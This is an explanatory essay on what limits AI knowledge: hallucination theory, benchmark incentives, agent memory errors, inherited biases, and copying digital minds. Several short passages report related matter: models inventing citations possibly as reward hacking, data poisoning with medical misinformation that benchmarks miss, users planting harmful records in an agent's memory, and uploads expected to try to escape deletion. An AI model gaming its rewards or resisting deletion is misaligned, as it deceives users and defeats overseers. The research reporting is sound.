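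Finzi, Qiu and colleagues argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) that the standard theory of information misses much of what a mind with limited computing power can learn. One example is AlphaZero, which became superhuman at board games by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. They propose a measure called epiplexity for the structure that a limited learner can extract from data. A rough estimate is the area between a network's error curve during training and its final error level. Random passwords score low because the network's error barely falls, and a repetitive pattern scores low because the network learns it almost at once.

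AlphaZero didn't need human games because good play follows from the rules. Mathematics is similar. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI system that produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many with proofs that a computer can check. But the colour of a traffic light last Tuesday doesn't follow from anything a mind already knows. If the only evidence is one witness's report, and that report supports odds of 7 to 3, a thousand years of thought won't change those odds.

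### Why trained models make up facts

The weights of a language model cannot contain more information about the world than its training supplied. This explains why a model lacks some facts, but not why it hallucinates, producing plausible but false statements instead of answering "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) report asking a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

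Their theory starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. The result is called a base model. They show that a base model will produce false statements even if every statement in its training text is true.

The proof compares writing with judging. Imagine a test in which half of the statements are true and half are false, and the model accepts a statement if it gives it more than a certain probability. If the model misjudges a share m of the statements, then:

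share of its own statements that are false ≥ 2m − V/E − δ

V/E, which is usually small, is the number of true statements the model could make divided by the number of plausible false ones. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days when she gives a 30% chance of rain. Pretraining keeps δ small because the penalty −ln p is lowest, on average, when the model's probabilities match real frequencies. When V/E is also small, a well-calibrated model that misjudges 10% of the test will make false statements about 20% of the time or more.

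Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it has never seen. Kalai and colleagues use a method of Turing's to estimate how often a model will meet such a birthday. If a naturalist catches 100 butterflies and 20 of them are the only one of their species in the catch, the next butterfly has about a 20% chance of belonging to a new species. In the same way, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, about 20% of those in further text will be ones the model has never seen. Real text gives a date in such places, so a well-calibrated base model will also give one, and the date will nearly always be wrong.

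The facts seen once are therefore not necessarily the ones the model gets wrong. They indicate how many other facts it has never seen. If s is the share of facts seen once, N the number of training examples and W the number of possible wrong answers to each question, the full result is:

error rate ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For birthdays, W is 364. If s is 20% and calibration is perfect, the error rate is guaranteed to be at least about 8% with a million examples and 18% with 100 million. The rule of thumb that the error rate is at least s is therefore accurate only for very large amounts of text.

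Missing facts do not explain every hallucination. Training data usually mentions books and articles several times, yet models are notorious for inventing references. In a later version of the paper, Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than a database does.

### True text, false text and silence

The theory assumes that the training text is true. This makes its result stronger, because real text contains errors that a model can learn. In January 2025 Daniel Alber and colleagues reported that replacing 0.001% of a model's training tokens with medical misinformation made the model more likely to give harmful medical answers. The model did as well as before on standard medical tests, so those tests would not have revealed the problem.

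An earlier version of the theory, which Kalai and Santosh Vempala published in 2024, treated anything that the source of the training text might contain as a fact, as *Innovation* (2026) explains. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating if it wrote something true that was not in Wikipedia, but not if it repeated one of Wikipedia's mistakes. The 2025 version doesn't have this problem because it defines errors separately from the source.

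Researchers also disagree about whether hallucination is inevitable. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* maintains that fundamental limits and flawed data guarantee some baseline rate of it. Kalai and colleagues think it is inevitable only for base models, because a program with a calculator and a database of answers could say "I don't know" to any question these did not cover and never hallucinate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* accepts that accuracy can never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer, but points out that a model can decline to answer those. Declining avoids misleading the person who asked, but does not give them the information they wanted.

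### Tests that reward guessing

Developers train base models further, partly to make them more truthful. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist after this training because most tests reward guessing. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for saying "I don't know".

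*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly every question and got more than three quarters of them wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

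Their remedy is to state a penalty in each question. If a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, a model gains by guessing only when it is more than t sure. With t at 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model that is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 0.6, or 0.2 points, while one that is 70% sure can expect 0.7 − 0.9, or −0.2, and should decline to answer.

Some evidence suggests that incentives matter. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for "I don't know" during training could greatly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. This shows that changing the reward can help, but not that the usual rewards caused the problem.

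In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) looked for the cause of invented citations by asking open models at different stages of training 900 questions about law, science and medicine. The rate of invented citations rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after further training. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in the further-trained models but not in the base models. However, Naboulsi had predicted that training would increase the rate most where inventing citations was most tempting, and it did not. The models may also have supplied citations on request, real or not, simply because they had learned to follow instructions. Naboulsi concludes that whether the rewards are to blame is "possibly, but not proven".

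Companies may also have commercial reasons to let models guess. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield argued in September 2025 that people would abandon a chatbot that often gave "I don't know" as an answer. If he is right, better tests alone would not lead companies to sell models that guess less.

### How often models invent facts

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* also gives SimpleQA scores for four leading models of late 2025. It reports accuracy and a second score that subtracts a point for each wrong answer, so the difference between them is the share of wrong answers:

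| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong after a consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 20% |

For the check, each model answered every question twice and declined if its answers disagreed. This removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers, but also lowered the share of right answers by 3 to 13 percentage points. When told that each mistake would lose them 3 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question. The error rates are higher than a typical user would see, because SimpleQA's questions were chosen from those an earlier model sometimes got wrong.

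The website Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, got a record 57% of questions right on another knowledge test, AA-Omniscience. The site also reports that the model is wrong "nearly nine times out of ten" when it goes beyond its training data. That figure covers only the 43% of questions the model didn't get right. The model gave wrong answers to nearly nine tenths of those instead of declining to answer, which is about 39% of all questions.

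Language models differ widely in how often they invent an answer when they lack information. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* (2026) tested 57 models on 200 made-up microbe names and explicitly allowed them to reply that a species was unknown. The rate of invented answers ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano to 92% for a small Llama model. GPT-5-nano is also a small model, so a model does not need an unusually large store of facts to recognise a gap in its knowledge.

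Giving a model access to documents reduces hallucinations but does not eliminate them. Varun Magesh and colleagues reported in 2025 that legal research tools that searched case law before answering hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions.

### Biases learned from people

A machine can also inherit human habits of reasoning from its sources. Sotala gives the example of someone who is asked how much a company will grow in five years and instead answers the simpler question of how fast it has grown so far. He suggests that an upload might have to edit out such biases, while a designed AI "might never have the biases in the first place". Language models learn from what people have written, so they are neither copies of brains nor designed in the way he had in mind.

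In 2017 Aylin Caliskan and colleagues found that word vectors learned from web text reproduced associations known from psychological tests on people, such as linking men's names with careers and women's with family. In 2024 Simon Malberg and colleagues tested 20 language models for 30 decision-making biases and found each bias in at least some models.

These findings do not show which stage of training causes the biases. To test this, Itay Itzhak and colleagues took two base models in 2025 and swapped the data used for their later training. Across more than 30 biases, models that shared a base were more alike than models that shared later training data. This is good evidence that many biases come from pretraining, which uses most of the human text.

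Later training can add other biases. In 2025 Vanessa Cheung and colleagues found that chatbots facing moral dilemmas preferred inaction more strongly than people did, and tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question. Comparisons between models suggested that both tendencies came from training them to be chatbots. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* (2026) warns that such training also makes models inclined to agree with their users. A researcher who asks a model to comment on a mistaken idea may therefore get agreement that looks like an independent opinion.

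Some inherited biases disappear as models improve. In 2023 Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues found that earlier language models tended to give the tempting wrong answer to certain puzzles, much as people do, while ChatGPT mostly avoided it. Sotala could still be right about minds built in some other way, but a machine that learns from human text starts out with some human biases.

### When an agent's own notes are wrong

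Agents also learn from sources they write themselves. An agent's external store preserves notes exactly, including any mistakes in them. A note can also become wrong later. "The supplier charges £40" becomes false when the price goes up. A note that records the source and date, such as "the supplier's website gave a price of £40 on 3 March", remains true. If the agent copies the first note into five weekly summaries, it will have six statements of the price but only one observation.

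Zidi Xiong and colleagues reported in 2025 that agents tend to imitate stored records of similar tasks, so a mistake in one record can spread to later tasks and then into new records. Adding records selectively and deleting poor ones improved performance by an average of 10 percentage points over keeping everything. Later that year, Ding Chen and colleagues tested several memory systems and found that errors accumulated as the systems extracted and updated facts from conversations, and that these errors carried over into their answers.

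Rewriting notes is also risky. In October 2025 Qizheng Zhang and colleagues described an agent that kept a growing set of notes on how to do its tasks. With 18,282 tokens of notes, it was 66.7% accurate. At the next step, the model rewrote the notes as a 122-token summary, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had reached without notes. Zhang's team avoided such collapses by adding and revising individual entries instead of rewriting all the notes.

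People can deliberately corrupt an agent's notes. Shen Dong and colleagues showed in 2025 that an ordinary user could plant harmful records in an agent's memory just by talking to it, without access to the files. Even after an agent updates its notes correctly, outdated notes can still interfere with current ones.

An agent that stores the source and date of each note can recheck the note later, but checking takes time. If it rechecked every note before each use, it would gain little from keeping notes.

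### Limits that apply to any mind

Better sources and better notes would still leave limits that no mind could escape. Genewein and colleagues list six that would apply even to a superintelligence:

| Limit | Examples |
|---|---|
| Physics | Signals cannot outrun light; erasing information takes energy; a finite space with finite energy can hold only so much information |
| Real time | Organisms, economies and the weather change at their own pace, unless a simulation can replace watching them |
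| Physical manipulation | Building things takes time, energy and materials, and some arrangements of matter are impossible |
| Ignorance, observation and control | Incomplete knowledge and imprecise measurements limit what a mind can predict or control |
| Complexity | Some problems take an impractical number of steps to solve |
| Logic | No program can work out, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop |

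They warn that this list rarely settles whether a particular achievement, such as a cure for ageing, is possible. For instance, limits from complexity often describe the worst case, and a good approximation may be much easier to find.

Imprecise measurement limits prediction most severely in chaotic systems, where small errors grow quickly. If the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, measuring today's weather twice as precisely extends the useful forecast by only two days, and measuring it about 1,000 times as precisely extends it by 20 days.

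In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that a mind's surroundings put a hard limit on its intelligence. He cited children who grew up without human company and never caught up with others, and said that people with extremely high IQ scores rarely achieve more than everyone else. In his view, most of what we call human intelligence lies outside the brain, in language, books and tools, so a better brain alone would gain little.

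What a mind can learn depends on its brain as well as its surroundings. In 1931 Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their infant son. After nine months she had still not learned to speak. A machine's surroundings also need not resemble one person's, because it could draw on large libraries and thousands of instruments at once.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, listed five limits on the returns to greater intelligence: the speed of the outside world, the need for data, the inherent complexity of some systems, constraints from people (such as laws and habits) and the laws of physics. In particle physics, for example, theorists are already very able but have little data to choose between their theories, so a superintelligence might not do much better, except perhaps by getting a larger particle accelerator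 built sooner.

### Collecting and checking more evidence

People usually stop well short of these limits because collecting evidence takes effort. Someone with a free afternoon might interview one witness to the traffic light, while a digital mind could run copies of itself and interview 30 at once. Some witnesses will disagree, and each "green" cancels one "red". If each witness is right 70% of the time, the correct colour gains an average lead of four votes for every ten interviews. A lead of nine votes, which would take about 23 interviews, gives odds of more than 1,000 to 1 that the leading colour is correct.

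A fast reader with a good memory can also spot reports that are not independent. If 200 articles misspell the witness's name in the same way, they probably share a source. Noticing this doesn't violate the data-processing inequality, because the clue was already in the articles. A person could find it too, but might need weeks to compare all the articles.

Genewein and colleagues expect AIs to exchange experience quickly, but caution that watching what others did may not be enough to learn how to make decisions. For example, hospital records might show that patients who took a drug died more often than those who didn't. The drug might be harmful, or doctors might have given it mainly to the sickest patients. More records of the same kind may not show which explanation is right, but an experiment that assigns the drug at random can. A digital mind could help design the trial, but it would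 still have to wait to see how the patients fared.

Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around many of the obstacles on his list over time. He predicted that AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. He heads an AI company, so he has a stake in that forecast. The forecast also depends on how often better experiments can replace slow ones.

More investigation helps only if it brings in new evidence. Having more copies of one model read an ambiguous statement may not help, because they may all misread it in the same way. Thirty witnesses cannot help establish the colour of a traffic light if the same lorry blocked their view of it. If nobody saw the light and no camera recorded it, a digital mind may have no better way than a person to find out its colour.

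## Whether people with tools have the same advantages

Few people do skilled work unaided, but the argument for a machine advantage compares the machine with an unaided person. An accountant has a spreadsheet that adds thousands of figures without error, a search engine, and exact copies of every letter her firm has sent. A machine that offered only fast arithmetic and exact records would add little to what she already has.

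A fair comparison of memory has to allow both a person's notebook and a model's external store, or neither. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues gave language models no credit for notes when they scored memory, so a person tested under that rule would have to put her notebook away.

Tools also keep improving, so what people can do with them keeps changing. Genewein and colleagues point out that people could in theory match a superintelligence at any task by building one and giving it the task. To rule this out, they require a superintelligence to outperform groups of tens of thousands of experts who have ten years to spend on one problem but only the technology of 2010. Sumner's port of Bun raises the same difficulty on a small scale, because it was both the work of one person with a tool and the work of 64 agents.

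### Otto's notebook

*The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) argues that some tools are literally part of a person's mind, which is a stronger claim than the objection requires. One of its examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes together. Turning a shape on the screen by 90 degrees takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while imagining the same turn takes about 1,000. Players often turn a shape just to find out whether it will fit. Clark and Chalmers reason that if turning it in the head counts as thinking, so does turning it on the screen.

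Their best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook. To get to the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address, 53rd Street, while Inga remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she thought about it. They reason that Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it might help, finds things in it easily, and trusts it automatically. He also wrote each entry because he accepted it at the time, though they are less sure that belief requires this.

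Critics such as Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa reply that connecting a tool to a mind does not make it part of that mind. This dispute doesn't affect a comparison of performance, since Otto reaches the museum either way. The conditions are still useful because they describe how a tool must work to replace memory, and most tools don't meet them. A diary fails the first condition if its owner often answers "I don't know" without opening it. Clark and Chalmers thought in 1998 that the internet would fail several of the conditions for most people.

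They also imagine a woman whose own memory has only a slow link to the rest of her brain, and conclude that she would still have beliefs. That seems right, but the slow link would greatly limit how much she could get done.

### Organisations

According to Sotala, Bach argued in 2010 that companies, governments, churches and universities are already intelligent agents more powerful than any individual. Bach expected artificial general intelligence to make them more powerful still, but not to bring a change in kind.

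Organisations have several of the advantages that people expect of machines. Their archives outlast their members, thousands of people can work at once, and shifts keep a rested person on duty all night. Sotala argues that adding people lets an organisation do more work in parallel but does not speed up work that has to be done in series. Peer review can catch one person's bias, but groups develop biases of their own, such as groupthink. He suggests that the largest weakness of organisations may be that they become less efficient as they grow and that small interest groups can divert them from their original goals.

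Communication accounts for part of that loss. A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 people make 45 pairs and 1,000 people make 499,500. A hierarchy reduces the number of conversations, but a message may then pass through several managers, each of whom shortens it.

Replacing a tired worker with a rested one also has a drawback, because the rested worker doesn't know what the tired one has learned. In 2014 Amy Starmer and colleagues reported on nine hospitals that trained junior doctors to hand over their patients in a standard way. Medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. This was a before-and-after comparison, but it suggests doctors had been losing important information at each change of shift.

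Sotala's reply is less convincing where he assumes that digital minds would co-operate smoothly. The agents in the Bun port got in one another's way, and a thousand agents have as many pairs that may need to coordinate as a thousand people do. His argument about copying is stronger, because a company can't make a copy of its best engineer.

### Checklists in surgery

Checklists are meant to prevent lapses, such as forgetting to give an antibiotic before an operation. Alex Haynes and colleagues tested the World Health Organization's 19-item surgical checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (2009) compares 3,733 patients who had operations before the hospitals introduced the checklist with 3,955 who had them afterwards. The death rate fell by almost half.

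Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, made the same kind of comparison with more than 200,000 operations and found almost no change. In both studies, anything else that changed at the hospitals in the meantime could have affected the results. A trial in two Norwegian hospitals dealt with this problem by having surgical teams start using the checklist at different times, in random order. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, call this a stepped wedge design. Patient Safety Solutions' *The Great Checklist Debate* (2015) gives their results:

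| Study | Design | Complications | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues | Before and after, 8 hospitals | 11.0% to 7.0% | 1.5% to 0.8% |
| Urbach and colleagues | Before and after, 101 hospitals | 3.86% to 3.82% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Haugen and colleagues | Randomised start dates, 2 hospitals | 19.9% to 11.5% | 1.6% to 1.0% |

The fall in deaths in Norway could have been due to chance, but the fall in complications was too large for that. The Ontario result is consistent with checklists having a smaller but useful effect. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, which rules out a fall as large as the 47% in the first study.

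One possible explanation is that Ontario's hospitals had less room to improve, since about 61% of the operations were on patients who didn't stay in hospital. But deaths among patients who did stay fell only from 1.71% to 1.58%. Another is that staff filled in the form without making every check. Nearly all the large community hospitals later reported using the checklist in 99% or 100% of operations. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* disputes those figures, drawing on an editorial by Lucian Leape of Harvard.

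*Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* reviewed 25 studies of the checklist. According to a summary by AHRQ PSNet, an American government website on patient safety, complications fell in places with few resources, but the checklist did not appear to be effective in developed countries. The Norwegian trial is an exception, so wealth cannot be the whole explanation.

People can tick an item on a paper checklist without doing the check, which a conventional program cannot do. Hospitals can also build checks into their equipment. In 2010 Eric Poon and colleagues reported on a system in which nurses scanned barcodes on each drug and the patient's wristband, and a computer compared them with the prescription. Excluding timing errors, nurses made errors with 6.8% of doses in units with the system, compared with 11.5% in units without it.

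### People working with AI

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments, published between 2020 and 2023, that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI outperformed people alone by an average of 0.64 standard deviations. But the teams did 0.23 standard deviations worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. They tended to outperform the better one when that was the person, and to do worse than it when it was the AI.

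A person who reviews a good system's answers can make the results worse. Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 cases right, and a doctor reviews its answers. She corrects half of its 10 mistakes but overrules a tenth of its 90 right answers. Together they get 90 + 5 − 9, or 86, cases right. To improve on the AI, she has to be more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to overrule a right one. If the AI were right 99% of the time, she would have to be more than 99 times as likely.

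Later experiments used language models. In 2025 Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 92 doctors written cases about managing patients' care and allowed a randomly chosen half to use GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than the others but took about two minutes longer per case. GPT-4 alone did about as well as the doctors who used it.

Members of the public got much less out of similar models. In a randomised study published in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. When the models received the full descriptions directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models named one in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who used whatever sources they liked. Some users left out important symptoms, and some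 failed to pick the right suggestion from the model's reply.

A Swedish trial of breast screening, with more than 100,000 women, had better results. An AI system rated the risk in each scan, and usually one radiologist read the low-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones. In the final results, published in 2026, this method detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% when two radiologists read every scan without AI. It did not produce more false alarms, and it reduced the number of readings by 44%. The radiologists did not have to decide when to consult the AI, because it had already assessed every scan.

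### Noticing that a lookup is needed

Someone with an excellent reference book still has to think of opening it. In a 2014 review of studies, Guilherme Del Fiol and colleagues found that doctors raised about one question for every two patients. The doctors tried to answer only 51% of these questions, although they found answers to 78% of those they pursued.

Doctors may also not realise when they need help. In 2013 Ashley Meyer and colleagues gave 118 doctors two easier and two harder cases to diagnose. The doctors were right 55% of the time on the easier cases and 6% on the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10.

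A cheap enough lookup makes this judgement less important. If p is the chance that a remembered fact is wrong, L the time that a mistake would cost and C the time that a lookup takes, then looking the fact up saves time on average when:

pL > C

If a mistake would waste an hour, a person who needs 30 seconds to look up a fact should check any fact that has more than a 1 in 120 chance of being wrong. A program that needs a tenth of a second should check if the chance is more than 1 in 36,000. Hardly anyone can judge such small chances, so the program might as well check every time.

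Engineers can build automatic lookup into a language model. RETRO, which Sebastian Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2021, searched a database of up to two trillion tokens for related passages after every 64 tokens of text, so the search did not depend on the model detecting its own uncertainty. With 7.5 billion weights, RETRO predicted text about as well as models with around 25 times as many.

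Most current agents use a search engine more like a person does, by deciding when to search. In January 2026 Vercel, which makes tools for web developers, reported testing an agent on programming tasks that required features too new to be in the model's training data. The agent could open a package of documentation when needed, but in 56% of cases it never did, and its success rate was 53%, the same as without the package. Explicit instructions to use the package raised the success rate to 79%. When Vercel instead put a short index of the documentation in the agent's context at every step, the agent completed all the tasks.

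The company was testing its own product, but the results match the problem that doctors have. The agent could read the documentation in seconds but often didn't look at it. Cheng Qian and colleagues found in 2025 that models also make the opposite mistake, often using tools for questions they could have answered without them. Training models to judge what they already knew reduced tool use by 24% and improved their results.

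An agent also takes more than a tenth of a second to look something up if it has to write a query, wait for a website and read several pages. A builder can make a digital mind look things up automatically, but many of today's agents, like people, have to remember to check.

### Copies and saved states

Tools such as notebooks and search engines don't let people copy themselves. Sotala writes that copying a digital mind costs nothing beyond the hardware to run it, whereas raising and educating a person takes two or three decades. In the passage that AI Impacts reprints, Bostrom adds that a child is born with no memory of what its parents learned, while a copied program keeps everything.

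Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, extended the idea of replacing a tired upload with a rested copy to cover every short task. The operators would save the upload's state when it was working best, start a new copy from that state for each task, and delete the copy afterwards. For a longer job, the upload would first study the material, and the operators would then save a new state and start several copies from it, each doing one part. Shulman estimated that this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour.

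The method requires copies that are willing to be deleted, and Shulman expected uploads who cared about their own survival to try to escape. It also loses whatever a copy learns during its task, unless the copy passes it on first. The next copy is rested but, like a doctor starting a shift, has to be told what happened before.

Language models already work in a similar way. A company can run thousands of copies of the same weights, and every new conversation starts from the same state. Operators can also save a model's calculations on a long document and start many conversations from that point, as Shulman proposed for an upload that had studied its material. When Anthropic introduced this feature in 2024, it charged a tenth of the usual price for text the model had already processed.

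People can use these copies as tools, as Sumner did. But a surgeon who hires an assistant or runs a thousand copies of a model still has only one copy of her own skill, and she gets tired.

### Pooling what copies learn

Bostrom imagined a billion copies of a program sharing their databases every hour, so that each copy would know what any of them had learned. The copies would need a standard format for memories, which he expected the first uploads to lack.

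Identical neural networks meet this condition, because each weight has the same role in every copy. Genewein and colleagues note that such copies can share what they learn by averaging their updates. Suppose n copies start with the same weights w, and each uses an equal number of examples to calculate a gradient g, which shows how changing each weight would affect the penalty. They can all then move to:

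new w = w − η(g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)/n

Here η sets the size of the step. Apart from rounding, the result is the same as if one copy had processed all the examples in that step. Developers routinely train large models this way, dividing the examples among thousands of chips.

Pooling usually stops when people start using the model, because the weights then stay fixed. One exception is a model that the company Cursor described in September 2025, which suggests the next edit to a programmer's code. Cursor retrained it several times a day, using data on whether users accepted its suggestions. One resulting version made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them 28% more often. The model had in effect learned from thousands of programmers, which no human assistant could match, though what it learned was narrow and the feedback was immediate.

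Copies that have learned different things for a long time are harder to combine. Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues trained copies of an image-recognition model on eight different tasks, then added the resulting weight changes to the original model. The combined model averaged about 99% of the separate copies' accuracy when it had the changes from two tasks, but only about 91% when it had the changes from all eight. New skills can interfere with one another even when the copies use the same format.

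Models with different designs cannot exchange weights in this way, but they can share text, as people do. An agent that reads another's notes has to find the right ones and may misunderstand them, as a new employee might. Two uploads of different people would also have to explain things to each other in words, because their brains would have stored the same fact in different patterns of synapses.
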